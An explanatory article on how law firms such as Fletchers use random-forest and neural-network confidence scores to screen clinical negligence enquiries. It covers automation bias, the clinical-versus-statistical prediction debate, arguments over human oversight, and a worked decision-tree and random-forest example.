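# Confidence scores in deciding which cases to accept: random forests, neural networks and automation bias

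## How a law firm chooses its cases, and where a score enters

When somebody new asks a law firm for help, the firm decides whether to take the case, investigate it further or turn it away. This decision is called case acceptance. Lawyers and intake staff have traditionally made it by reading a short account of what happened and judging whether it could lead to a claim. Some firms now also give them a confidence score, usually a percentage, which a model calculates from the details of the enquiry. A model is a program whose internal settings come from past examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Some public agencies screen incoming cases in a similar way.

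The clearest documented example in a law firm is Fletchers, an English firm with its roots in Southport. It represents people with serious injuries and specialises in clinical negligence, which is a breach of a legal duty of care that directly harms a patient. Its tool is called SIDSS (Structured Information Decision Support Systems). The first version was a random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees, each trained on a random sample of past cases. A later version used neural networks, which pass their inputs through layers of adjustable weights to produce a score. How much a lawyer should trust the percentage depends on what it predicts, how the model calculates it, and how people tend to act once they have seen a number.

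### Why the firm has to choose quickly

The pressure comes from how these lawyers are paid. Legislation removed legal aid from most clinical negligence claims in 2013, and "no win, no fee" agreements took its place. Fletchers' *Finding the best medical negligence solicitors* explains to prospective clients that they pay nothing if the claim fails and give up a percentage of the compensation if it succeeds. A losing defendant, often the National Health Service (NHS), also pays legal costs, but the firm works unpaid until the claim succeeds.

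In an interview with the journalist Catherine Baksi for a 2026 feature, the claimant lawyer Nina Ali described two patients with the same injury, each off work for three years. One earned £10,000 a year and the other £1 million. Both claims need the same work, which Ali estimates at £100,000 in legal costs, but very few lawyers will take the £30,000 claim, while many will want the £3 million one.

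NHS figures fit her account. The National Audit Office's *Costs of clinical negligence* (2025) found that claims settled for £25,000 or less in 2024-25 involved £143 million in legal costs for both sides combined and £39 million in damages. A year later, according to Legal Futures' *NHS bill for legal costs flatlines*, the NHS was paying claimants' lawyers an average of £30,264 per claim in that band, more than the £25,000 maximum award. Those payments go to lawyers who win, and NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the NHS in England, settled 48 per cent of its 2024-25 claims without damages. The National Audit Office notes that the official figures leave out what claimants' firms spent on unsuccessful claims, so that amount is unknown. A firm that accepts a case it should have declined (a wrongful acceptance) can therefore spend months on it, pay medical experts' fees and earn nothing.

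The firm can't avoid this by fully investigating every enquiry first, because there are too many. In the University of Liverpool's *Developing AI for the legal sector*, a sponsored article, Fletchers' head of integration, Dan Taylor, speaks of thousands of enquiries every month. Even two thousand a month would make 24,000 a year at one firm. NHS Resolution's *Annual report and accounts 2025/2026* counts 15,236 new clinical claims against the whole NHS in England. Some of Fletchers' callers will have had private treatment, which falls outside that count, but most will plainly never have a claim with anyone. Morrish Solicitors' *Only 0.6% of medical accident victims bother to claim*, an older page from another firm, gives a rough illustration in which a firm might decline seven of ten enquiries at once, investigate three and then drop one of those. Nobody seems to have published a measured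 rate.

When the firm chooses a case, it has little more than the client's own story. It gets the medical records and the expert's opinion later, by paying for an investigation. Civil cases are hard to predict even after they reach court. The model in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) predicted the correct outcome (the plaintiff wins, the plaintiff loses, or the parties settle) for 61 per cent of about 140,000 documents. The facts of the case contributed most to its predictions, and information about judges and law firms contributed comparatively little. A first phone call gives the firm only an outline of those facts.

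The opposite mistake, wrongly rejecting a case, harms the client. An injured person generally has three years to start a claim under the Limitation Act 1980, but *16 ways you can improve the chances of your personal injury claim*, a guide on Quittance's claims-marketing site, warns that some solicitors reject anyone with less than 12 or even 18 months left. A client whom one firm rejects halfway through the second year may therefore find that other firms refuse the case because too little time remains. Penningtons Manches' *Clinical negligence team achieves successful outcomes for cases rejected by other firms* describes clients who recovered damages after another firm had rejected them, but the firm chose these examples to advertise itself, and they don't show how common the mistake is.

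A firm that turns away a good case also loses a fee, but it will probably never find out. If it accepts a bad case, the loss eventually shows up in its accounts. Even before firms used scores, commercial pressure therefore led them to learn fairly well how to avoid bad cases, but they remained poor at noticing the good ones they had turned away.

### How Fletchers came to build its tool

Fletchers first tried to adapt IBM's software, and spent a year with the company to see whether programs based on Watson, IBM's artificial intelligence system, could support legal decisions. The obstacle was money, as Taylor told Legal Futures that the firm could have spent several million pounds with no guarantee of achieving anything (*Law firm to “harness power of ChatGPT” for clinical negligence cases*).

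The firm's next attempt was a partnership with the University of Liverpool. In December 2016, Claims Magazine's *Fletchers partners with Liverpool University in bid to improve client experience* (2016) reported that the firm had recruited two PhD students to work beside its own programmers. The arrangement was a Knowledge Transfer Partnership, a British scheme that uses public money to bring university expertise into a business. Innovate UK, a government agency, gave £225,000 and the firm agreed to match it. In Legal Futures' *Injury firm teams up with university in bid to develop AI*, the chief executive, Ed Fletcher, would not say much about the project, but said he hoped to capture what more than 100 medical negligence lawyers knew and make it available to everyone in the firm.

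That partnership ended in 2018, and Fletchers kept both researchers as employees. Its lawyers have used the resulting tool since 2021, according to a sponsored article by Katie Atkinson, the professor who led the Liverpool research, and Noah Milton, whom Fletchers hired in 2023 to run its AI work. Atkinson and Milton say the tool is meant to filter out cases that are very unlikely to be accepted, and they insist that people keep all of the decision-making power.

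Taylor described three versions of the system to Legal Futures. The first was the random forest. The second, he said, introduced machine learning and neural networks, but a random forest is itself a machine-learning method, so the new part must have been the neural networks. Work on the third was just beginning when he spoke, probably in 2023, and would apply language models like ChatGPT's to the firm's own data. Fletchers had also developed a companion system, MEDSS, to help lawyers decide what to do once the medical evidence had come in, but was not yet using it.

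Fletchers then announced a second Liverpool partnership, which would start in November 2023 and run for four years, this time entirely at the firm's expense. It planned to use language models, among other technologies. The plans had broadened by then. In Legal Futures' *Law firm AI project could provide lawyers with file summaries*, Milton described tools to summarise case files, do legal research, draft letters and put together bills. At a solicitors' conference in Manchester in 2024, he called the reading of medical records the most exciting thing in development. His current staff profile, Fletchers' *Noah Milton*, mentions a team of more than ten and tools for paginating medical records and drafting bills, but not SIDSS. Fletchers does not appear to have said anything new in public about the screening tool since the 2024 talk, so it is unclear whether the third version ever reached the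 lawyers.

People in the industry told the National Audit Office that venture capitalists were increasingly interested in clinical negligence firms, and that these investor-backed companies were reportedly using AI to triage claims. Atkinson's group began another three-year project in March 2026, with Carpenters Group, an insurance and legal services company. The University of Liverpool's *University and Carpenters Group partner on AI-powered case allocation innovation* (2026) describes a tool for sending each case to the right team, not for deciding whether to accept it.

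In July 2026 the technology company Monks (2026) and the American firm Watts Law announced a "case qualification" platform, which comes closer to the decision to accept a case. The companies say it reads claim documents, extracts and checks the important data, tests eligibility against defined legal criteria, estimates damages and assembles a file for an attorney, in minutes rather than hours. An attorney reviews every case before any legal action. The announcement describes AI-powered document processing and configurable rules. It does not specify whether language models read the documents, though that would be the obvious way to build the platform in 2026. It mentions no percentage and gives no error rates.

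### One enquiry, step by step

An emergency department diagnosed a hypothetical caller's broken wrist as a sprain and sent him home. Eight months later, he can't go back to work as a joiner. A member of the firm's staff takes down the details and asks for his consent to put them through SIDSS. The firm puts every case through SIDSS if the caller consents, however large the case is.

The details then become features, the separate pieces of information that a model takes as input. Fletchers has not published its list, but plausible features for this caller would be the kind of treatment, the injury, the length of the delay before the right diagnosis, the time since the accident and the effect on his earnings. The model cannot use anything that nobody asked about or that has no field on the form.

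Legal Futures describes the next step as a comparison with the tens of thousands of earlier cases in the firm's database. With a random forest or a neural network, that comparison has mostly happened beforehand, in training, when an algorithm adjusted the model until its outputs came close to the recorded answer for each past case, called its label. The model doesn't normally go back through the old files when a new client arrives. The labels could be "accepted" and "declined", or "won" and "lost". Public accounts differ on which of these SIDSS predicts. Atkinson and Milton write about the likelihood of acceptance, while the University of Liverpool's *From a KTP project to transforming how the legal sector uses AI* refers to the likelihood of success.

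The model produces a percentage, which is a confidence score for whether the firm should go on investigating. Turning that score into a recommendation requires a cut-off, the score at which the recommended action changes. If the joiner's case scores 12 per cent, the advice is to reject it with a cut-off of 30 per cent, but to continue with a cut-off of 10 per cent. Fletchers has not disclosed what its cut-off is or who chose it.

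The lawyer on the case may ignore the score. Taylor presented this freedom as a reassurance to clients that AI alone was not making the decisions. A decision against the model's recommendation is an override. Rejected cases go to what the firm calls an "overturn team", which checks whether the firm should investigate after all. If a case passes this screening, the firm begins the ordinary, expensive work of requesting the records and then getting an expert's opinion.

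The University of Liverpool's *AI and the law* describes the checking differently. It says Fletchers' lawyers assessed every case that went through the system, not only the rejected ones, to see whether they agreed with it. Both accounts could be true of different periods. It would make sense for lawyers to review every case during a trial of the system, but if they still did so in daily use, it is hard to see how it would save time.

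The university also calls the tool explainable, meaning that it can give reasons a person can follow. The Liverpool group has long had this aim, and its other systems set out the arguments for and against a legal conclusion. The claim is a little hard to reconcile with Taylor's description, since forests and neural networks don't produce such reasons unless somebody adds a method to extract them. No public account describes anything the joiner's lawyer might see besides the "12 per cent".

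### The firm's figures

All the published performance figures come from Fletchers or its academic partner. Neither appears to have published a technical description of SIDSS or an audit of its errors, although the university's sponsored article mentions that staff audit the model's data.

Taylor claims the tool has saved "tens of thousands of hours" of staff time. That is believable, since a firm that handled two thousand enquiries a month and saved half an hour on each would save 12,000 hours a year. Taylor also said the overturn team agreed with SIDSS in an "overwhelming number of cases", which might mean that the recommendations were good or that the team had got used to agreeing.

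The most specific figures come from Milton's 2024 talk, which the Law Gazette reported. The system had 70,000 cases to learn from, and when it recommended rejection, a human with the same information would have made the same decision 91 per cent of the time. It was weaker at identifying claims that the firm should definitely pursue, but the report gives no figure for this. There is some doubt about which version Milton was describing, because the Law Gazette says the system began less than a year before the talk, while Atkinson and Milton say lawyers had been using a tool since 2021.

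The 91 per cent figure means that about nine in every hundred recommended rejections were cases that a human would have kept. In a thousand rejections, that is about ninety people, whom the overturn team exists to find. Judging the figure also requires the base rate, which here is the share of all incoming cases that lawyers reject. If Fletchers' lawyers turned away seven enquiries in ten, as in the Morrish illustration, rejecting everybody would be right 70 per cent of the time without a model, and 91 per cent would be a real improvement. If they turned away nine in ten, 91 per cent would be barely better than rejecting everybody. Fletchers has not published its base rate, so an outsider can't tell which of these is closer to the truth.

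### What "90 per cent" can mean

A percentage next to a case can naturally be read as the chance that the case is acceptable, or as the model's certainty in its recommendation, whether that is to accept or decline the case. People easily confuse the two.

Suppose the model gives the joiner's case a 10 per cent chance of being acceptable. A screen built on the first reading shows "10%", while one built on the second shows "reject, 90%". The model's calculation is the same, but a lawyer used to the first kind of screen who glances at the second could mistake one of the day's weakest enquiries for one of the best.

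When there are only two possible answers and the cut-off is 50 per cent, the certainty in the recommendation is simply the larger of p and 1 − p, where p is the chance that the case is acceptable. This conversion can fail when the cut-off moves. A firm that worries about wrongful rejections might set it at 20 per cent. A case with p at 30 per cent then gets the advice to continue, even though the model rates it as more likely unacceptable than not. The advice can be sensible, because another hour of checking costs less than losing a good claim. But "continue, 30% certain" would look absurd on a screen, and "continue, 70% certain" would be false. A single number can't show both how strong the case is and how firm the advice is in this situation.

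Legal Futures describes the SIDSS score as a percentage "as to whether the firm should continue to investigate", which sounds like the first reading, while the name "confidence score" suggests the second. Milton's 91 per cent is a success rate over a large batch of past recommendations, so it fits neither reading, and the joiner's own score could be far above or below it. Under either reading, the score can also be inaccurate. For example, a model can give a score of 90% to a group of cases of which lawyers would accept only 60 in a hundred.

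### Automation bias

A score can also change the judgement of the person who reads it. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary information or one's own checking. Researchers usually divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. For example, the joiner's lawyer closes the file because the score is 12 per cent, even though she has strong evidence of negligence in a note that a radiologist reported the fracture on the first day and nobody acted on it. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. For example, the lawyer queues another client's file for investigation after it scores 85 per cent, but doesn't notice that the three-year limit runs out in five weeks, because no warning appeared and she had stopped checking dates herself.

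Fletchers' overturn team can catch the first mistake if its members judge the file without being swayed by the same 12 per cent score. It would never see the second client's file, because nobody rejected that case. Lawyers can also make the opposite mistake of ignoring a score that is right. If they did that often, the firm would still be spending the hours it bought the model to save.

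## Three views of how much the score should decide

How often lawyers make either mistake depends partly on how free their firm leaves them to disagree with the score. Some researchers would use the score alone to decide the clear cases and leave the doubtful ones to lawyers. Fletchers and its partners at Liverpool say the lawyer should see the score and make every decision. A group of critics, who write mostly about governments, reply that a human check is a safeguard only once somebody has shown that it catches errors. They add that some predictions about individuals shouldn't guide decisions at all.

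### Let the score settle the clear cases

In *Efficient and Effective Case Reject-Accept Filtering* (2018), Bevan, Torrisi and colleagues at the University of Liverpool proposed a simple version of this for law firms. They described the usual way of choosing cases as slow, subjective and dependent on experts. In their scheme, an administrator records the details at first contact and a model sorts the case into "definite reject", "definite accept" or further consideration, and only the last group needs a lawyer. When they tried this on old accident claims, they let the model decide the most confident tenth of cases at each end and left the other 80 per cent for people. They expected the share decided automatically to vary with a firm's field and business strategy.

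A caller with a hopeless case would get an answer the same day, and could try another firm while there was still time to claim. The lawyers would have more time for doubtful cases, where an hour of attention might change the answer. Atkinson and Milton make a similar argument about time, though they don't want the model to decide anything. Milton writes that sorting enquiries faster lets a firm take on more of them, including the smaller claims that many firms now avoid.

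The case for trusting a number over a professional is much older than machine learning, and psychologists know it as the dispute over clinical and statistical prediction. In clinical prediction, a person considers the facts, perhaps with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule such as an equation or a table combines the facts, and the same facts always give the same answer. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the comparison back to 1928, when the sociologist Burgess studied parole in Illinois. His rule counted how many of 21 factors were for or against each of 3,000 offenders. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the rule at predicting who would succeed on parole, but markedly worse at predicting who would fail, and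 they left many cases undecided.

Paul Meehl, a psychologist, found about 20 studies comparing human judgement with a formula for a book in 1954. By 1996 he and William Grove had 136, on subjects from medical diagnosis to the bankruptcy of firms. They counted a study as favouring one side only if the gap in accuracy was at least about as large as that between 50 and 60 per cent correct. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly level and 8 favoured the human. In most studies, the humans had all the information the formula used, and more. Their experience and training made little difference. Grove, Zald and colleagues report the same analysis more fully in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* and put the formula's average advantage at about 10 per cent.

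Nearly half the studies were ties. Meehl's side tends to count these in the formula's favor because it usually costs less, which is fair if cost is the only other consideration. Grove and Meehl's list of subjects does not include choosing legal cases.

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argued that a simple rule can do so well because experts are good at knowing which facts matter but bad at combining them. He cited a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom died. Doctors rated several features of each patient's biopsy and then gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the doctors' ratings of the separate features did predict survival time.

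Dawes also reviewed models that learn only from an expert's past judgements, not from the true outcomes. These models usually predicted better than the experts they were built from. At the University of Illinois, psychology students predicted the first-year grades of other graduate students from ten pieces of information, and the model built from each student's predictions was more accurate than that student. In a study of psychiatric diagnosis, 26 of 29 clinicians did worse than their own models. Dawes's explanation is that the model applies the expert's usual policy every time, while the expert's judgements vary with mood, context and irrelevant details.

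If a tool like SIDSS learned from lawyers' decisions, it could in principle be more reliable than those lawyers, but it would also repeat any mistake they made consistently. Dawes found that giving every factor equal weight worked even better than copying the human judges, so a model's advantage over the judges seems to come from consistency and not from any special wisdom in the judgements it copies.

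The closest parallel to a firm that rejects cases by score is graduate admissions in psychology at the University of Oregon. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, report that a formula could have screened out 55 per cent of the applicants the committee rejected without excluding anyone it accepted. Before the department relied on the formula, Dawes tested it by telling his colleagues that they would see only applicants above the cut-off, then including some from below it who seemed to have a particular strength. His colleagues didn't notice, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. The department later published the formula and told prospective applicants below a certain score not to waste their time and money.

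The Oregon test shows that the formula agreed with the committee, but not that the rejected applicants would have failed the course, since none of them took it. Fletchers' 91 per cent has the same weakness because it also measures agreement with people.

Dawes thought the formula was fairer as well as more accurate. If a committee admits someone with a low score because of a special talent, it turns away somebody with a higher score, who may have had an equal talent that nobody looked for. That argument is strong where the number of places is fixed. It is weaker for a law firm, which can sometimes take one more case, although its lawyers' hours are limited.

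In jury selection, American trial lawyers sometimes hire consultants to tell them which potential jurors are likely to favour the other side. Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning*, recruited mock jurors online, gave them a questionnaire and then asked for their verdicts in one written case about an employee's dismissal. Three consultants and a random forest predicted the verdicts from the questionnaires alone. On 137 jurors who were not in the training data, the forest was right 81.8 per cent of the time and the consultants' majority vote 69.3 per cent. Murthy and colleagues estimated the gain by resampling the jurors thousands of times, so their figure of 12.3 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 5.8 to 19.7) differs slightly from a simple subtraction. The forest was right and the consultants wrong about 21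 jurors, while the reverse happened with 4.

The published error rates imply that 78 of the 137 jurors favoured the plaintiff, so answering "plaintiff" every time would have scored 57 per cent. The consultants did better, but not by much. Still, the test suited the model, because one of the four questions most useful to the forest asked jurors outright which side would find it harder to convince them in a discrimination case. An injured person's first phone call seldom contains anything so direct. Real jurors may also behave differently from people recruited online, and another kind of case might give another result. Murthy and colleagues want the model to support and check human judgement, not to replace the consultants.

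### Show the score and let the lawyer decide

Katie Atkinson helped to write the 2018 sorting proposal, but her description of the tool that Fletchers uses is more cautious. Atkinson (2025), in *AI and law*, calls it a decision aid that lets staff assess in seconds whether a client has a strong case. The University of Liverpool says that the project never aimed to replace lawyers. The Law Gazette reports that Noah Milton said at the Manchester conference, "We are not trying to make a final judgement". It is hard to tell whether Atkinson changed her mind or thinks that a working product calls for more care than an experiment.

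The main argument for this arrangement is that a lawyer may have decisive information that the model lacks. Even Meehl accepted that this happens. In his example, an equation gives a professor an 84 per cent chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. Then a researcher learns that the professor broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. It would be absurd to keep relying on the equation. The radiologist's note in the joiner's case could be a fact of this kind. A lawyer can also ring the joiner and ask him something that isn't on the form.

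Some evidence from medicine supports this side. Dawes and colleagues mention a study in which a specialist who had examined intensive-care patients predicted their outcomes better than a scoring system did. They suspect that he had noticed things at the bedside that the system could not record. They propose adding such facts to the model, and point out that a later version of the scoring system outperformed clinical judgement. In business forecasting, Blattberg and Hoch recommended "50% model and 50% manager", because the managers had information that the models lacked. Fletchers' arrangement is different because a lawyer may ignore the score, whereas an average always gives the model half the weight.

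Grove and Meehl had a neat reply to people who rely on the broken leg. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and a lawyer overrides the score in a share *d* of all cases. If a share *q* of her overrides are right, then the score was right in the other 1 − *q*. She and the score agree everywhere else, so her accuracy minus the score's accuracy is:

*d* × (2*q* − 1)

Overriding the score reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. If a reviewer overrides the score in 100 of 1,000 cases and is right about 40 of them, the firm makes 20 more errors than if she had followed the score. Grove and Meehl conclude that people's overrides tend to be wrong, because people hardly ever beat the formula overall.

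Their own figures support a weaker claim. In the 64 studies where people and the formula did about equally well, either people seldom disagreed with the formula or they were right about half the time when they did. The arithmetic also counts all errors equally. A lawyer who often accepts low-scoring cases might make more mistakes than she would by following the score, and still be right to accept them, if each wrongful rejection does much more harm than a few wasted hours.

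Grove and Meehl themselves raise another difficulty. Many disagreements between a person and a formula arise because the person weighed the ordinary facts inconsistently, not because of a special fact. Those disagreements could hide a smaller number of good overrides, which a firm would lose if it banned overriding altogether. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two. If research confirmed this, they would have professionals generally follow the formula and override it only for a fact as clear as a leg in plaster. Fletchers' lawyers have more freedom to override, at least formally.

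Dawes and colleagues also doubted that experts improve a score once they can see it. In one experiment, people tried to pick the winners of a baseball award, and the experimenters told them about a simple rule that was right 70 per cent of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less. Both groups would have done better if they had always followed the rule. Dawes and colleagues note that researchers had tested this in only a few settings.

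Another defence of the human decision rests on the nature of legal data. Zeleznikow (2023) argues in *The benefits and dangers of using machine learning* that these data often consist of value judgements, which makes them less precise than medical data. His example is racial segregation in the United States. The Supreme Court held in 1896 that separate facilities could be equal, but in 1954, after considering sociological evidence, it held that segregated schools could never be equal. A model trained on the earlier rulings would presumably have predicted the wrong answer in 1954. The standard of acceptable care in clinical negligence also changes, though less dramatically, and a lawyer can take account of a new medical guideline before any past case reflects it.

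Zeleznikow also thinks that decisions with only two possible outcomes are harder than those with many. A judge dividing a couple's property can be slightly wrong, but a tribunal can only accept or refuse a refugee, and a wrong refusal is an enormous error. A firm's decision to turn the joiner away is closer to the tribunal's, although he may find another solicitor. Zeleznikow's ways to reduce ethical concerns include human review of any decision, better explanations and cleaner data.

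A solicitor is also responsible for her decision. A client who has lost the chance to sue can demand an explanation, and she can't give a good one if all she has is a percentage. Atkinson therefore worries about "black box" methods, whose statistical patterns don't amount to legal reasons. Her group's older systems apply explicit rules, so a lawyer who reads that such a system has treated an eight-month delay as harmless can dispute that specific finding. However, writing the rules takes experts a lot of time and the method doesn't scale easily, so Atkinson's group is now trying to combine it with machine learning.

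This position is weakest at the first reading of an enquiry, which is where Fletchers uses the score. The lawyer is supposed to have information that the model lacks, but at that stage she often has the same few details that went into it. Milton says the tool saves lawyers from reviewing cases with little information. She can learn more only by making a phone call or asking for a document, which takes the time the score was meant to save.

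### Make the human check prove itself

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks people put far too much faith in human review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that rely on it. Some restrict fully automated decisions, others insist that officials keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". All of them assume that a person can notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes. Green argues that the evidence is against this, because people often follow bad advice, and when they override an algorithm, they often do so in the wrong cases.

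If Green is right, a useless check can do harm. Because an official will sign off each decision, an agency may adopt a flawed algorithm that it would never have let decide alone. The official catches few of the errors, and everyone feels safer than they are. Green would therefore require an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one for that kind of decision at all and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public should then be able to review the agency's case and reject it.

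Dan Taylor told Legal Futures that clients take confidence from the lawyers' freedom to ignore the score. Green would ask whether they should. The firm would have to show how many good claims the overturn team recovers from the rejected pile and how many it misses. Showing that the team exists, or that it usually agrees with SIDSS, isn't enough. The firm might be able to measure this with something like Dawes's trick at Oregon. It could put some claims that it knows to be good into the rejected pile, with low scores attached, and count how many the team takes back out.

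Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, is more concerned with what happens to the reviewer. Her *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) is named after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the nearest human in a highly automated system can similarly protect the system's reputation, by taking the blame when something goes wrong despite having had little control over what the system did. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to take over a confusing situation without warning. Much of the public discussion afterwards was about the pilots' errors.

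The joiner's lawyer could end up in the same position. If she closes his file because of the 12 per cent and his claim later turns out to have been good, the firm can say that she was free to ignore the score. If she investigates and the claim fails, she has spent the firm's money despite the low score. Fletchers and Atkinson treat the lawyer's responsibility as protecting the client. Elish argues that responsibility protects nobody unless the lawyer also has the time, information and authority to decide differently.

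Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan go further in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They define "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. Courts do this when they use a score for the risk of reoffending, as do child-protection agencies when they score reports of neglect. Wang and colleagues examined eight such systems and found the same seven problems in each.

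Several of these problems would be familiar to a law firm. A good prediction doesn't always lead to a good decision, since a firm may know that a claim is likely to fail without knowing whether one more document would save it. Developers may not be able to measure what they care about, so they predict something easier to measure. The people whom the system judges may differ from the people in its training data. People may learn how to get a better score, as callers might if they found out which answers count. The remaining problems are that many social outcomes are hard for anyone to predict, that errors can affect some groups more than others in ways that a technical adjustment can't fix, and that a proper right of appeal takes up much of the time the system was meant to save. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to show that a system is not harmful before anyone uses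 it.

Their criticism fits SIDSS well if the percentage it gives is the chance that a claim will succeed, because that is a prediction about a client's future. It fits less well if the percentage is the chance that a lawyer would accept the case, because the model is then imitating a judgement the firm could make today, although a rejected client loses the same thing either way.

Meehl's side and these critics agree that people and models both predict badly. Dawes and colleagues describe a study of parole in Pennsylvania, where about a quarter of parolees got into trouble within a year. The interviewers' ratings predicted almost nothing, with a correlation of at most 0.06 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). A model using three simple facts about each prisoner reached 0.22, which accounts for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in outcomes. Dawes and colleagues see this as a reason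 to use the model, because a weak prediction is better than none, but Wang and colleagues consider a prediction that explains so little a poor basis for deciding what happens to a person.

Grove and Meehl also thought it strange to call an imperfectly tested formula unethical while relying every day on professional judgement that nobody had tested. This is a serious objection to the critics, because a firm that gives up its score still has to turn most callers away. Its lawyers would go back to reading short summaries, and their rate of wrongful rejection is unknown. The firm could instead publish a few fixed rules, such as refusing claims with too little time left. Those rules would be cruder than a model, but callers could see them and argue against them.

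### Where the views part

People would disagree much less if they knew more about how these scores work in practice, including how accurate the percentages are. A firm that automatically rejects everyone below 5 per cent needs its scores to be close to the truth, since nobody will look at those cases again. A firm that shows the score to a lawyer can use a rougher one, as long as she knows how rough it is.

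People could also agree that a score is accurate but disagree about whether it predicts the right thing. A model might perfectly predict which cases the firm's lawyers would accept, and so reproduce their habit of turning away good claims that look unpromising. Dawes might accept this model because it is consistent, while Wang and colleagues would say that the firm had automated the wrong decision.

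Fletchers' arrangement depends on lawyers following the score when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Meehl and Dawes expected professionals to override scores too often, while Green worries that they will defer when they shouldn't and override the wrong cases. How well lawyers use the score may depend on whether they have an hour for each file or only two minutes.

Even a firm that uses the score to decide the clear cases needs a way to find the good claims it has rejected, and evidence that this safeguard works.

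## How a random forest and a neural network each compute a percentage

Fletchers has not published the design of its random forest or neural network. Both methods are standard, though, so a small example with invented numbers can show how each computes a score.

This example uses a stronger enquiry than the joiner's, from a hypothetical bus driver. He went to an emergency department with stomach pain, and a doctor told him he had a stomach bug and sent him home. Two days later his appendix burst. He spent three weeks in hospital and has been off work for 16 weeks. The hospital has not admitted a mistake.

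### From a phone call to a row of numbers

Both models need numbers as inputs, and the answers on a form are easy to convert. Sixteen weeks is already a number, and a yes or no becomes 1 or 0. A field with several options, such as the hospital department, becomes one column per option, with a 1 in the column that applies. Every past case gets the same columns, so the firm's files become a table with one row per enquiry and a label at the end of each row.

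Much of what the driver says on the phone won't fit into a form. Bevan and colleagues had transcripts of telephone interviews for 40,000 accident claims. They turned each transcript into a "bag of words", a count of the words it contains, and added the names of people and organisations. A bag of words ignores word order, so "the doctor missed it, not the nurse" and "the nurse missed it, not the doctor" produce the same count. A common refinement called TF-IDF gives more weight to words that appear in few files, so "appendix" counts for more than "hospital".

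A newer method uses a language model to convert a whole passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings, such as "burst appendix" and "ruptured appendix", get similar lists. *Beyond IID* (Purucker et al., 2026) found that embeddings usually gave better predictions than TF-IDF when the entries averaged 50 characters or fewer, but TF-IDF did better on nearly all the datasets with longer texts. The study cut each embedding down to 32 numbers, which probably loses more of a long statement than of a short one. Since an interview transcript is long, a law firm would have to test both methods on its own files.

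### Growing one tree by hand

A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. Suppose the firm had only ten past cases and knew two facts about each.

| Weeks off work | Hospital admitted a mistake | Lawyers' decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | declined |
| 3 | no | declined |
| 4 | yes | declined |
| 6 | no | declined |
| 9 | yes | accepted |
| 14 | no | accepted |
| 15 | no | declined |
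| 20 | yes | accepted |
| 26 | yes | accepted |
| 40 | yes | accepted |

The algorithm starts with all ten cases together and looks for the question that best separates the accepted cases from the declined ones. The Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group is, equals 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of accepted cases. It is 0 for a group with only one kind of case and 0.5 for a group split evenly, as the ten cases are at the start.

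One possible question is whether the hospital admitted a mistake. The lawyers accepted four of the five cases with an admission and one of the five without. Each group has an impurity of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so this split reduces impurity by 0.18.

Asking whether the person was off work for more than seven weeks works better. The lawyers declined all four cases with shorter absences, which gives an impurity of 0, and accepted five of the six with longer ones, which gives 0.28. The average weighted by group size is 0.17, so the gain is 0.33. No other split of these ten cases gains as much, so this question goes at the top of the tree.

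For the six cases with longer absences, the best next question is whether the hospital admitted a mistake. The lawyers accepted all four cases in which it did and one of the two in which it didn't. The bus driver was off work for 16 weeks and the hospital made no admission, so he belongs with those two. If the tree stops there, the group is called a leaf, and the tree's score for him is 50 per cent.

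The algorithm could also continue splitting until every leaf is pure. It would then separate the last two cases at a threshold between 14 and 15 weeks. The driver's 16 weeks would put him with the declined case, and that one past case would lower his score from 50 per cent to 0.

### From one tree to a forest

Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, dealt with this fragility by growing many trees that differ by chance and letting them vote. Each tree is grown on a bootstrap sample of the past cases. The algorithm draws a case at random, puts it back and draws again until the sample is as large as the original table. Some cases appear more than once, and about a third don't appear at all. In the small example, the declined 15-week case would be missing from about 35 per cent of the samples, and most trees grown on those samples would accept the driver.

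The algorithm also chooses from only a few randomly selected features each time it splits a group. Breiman tried using one feature, and the whole number just below log₂(*M*) + 1, where *M* is the number of features. The documentation for scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning programs, suggests the square root of *M*. With 30 features, both formulas give five. If the algorithm could always choose from all 30, nearly every tree might split first on weeks off work, and many would make the same mistakes.

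Breiman showed why it helps if the trees differ. For a large forest, the error rate is at most

*r* × (1 − *s*²) / *s*²

where *r* is the average correlation between trees and *s* is the average margin by which votes for the right answer exceed votes for the wrong one. If 75 per cent of the trees are right on average, *s* is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. A correlation of 0.2 then gives an upper limit of 60 per cent on the error rate, and a correlation of 0.1 gives 30 per cent. These limits are too loose to predict how often a real forest will be wrong, but they show how much the forest gains when its trees make different mistakes.

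In Breiman's first set of experiments, forests made fewer errors than single trees on all 19 datasets. On 1,000 German credit records, for example, single trees had an error rate of 33.3 per cent, compared with 24.4 per cent for forests of 100 trees.

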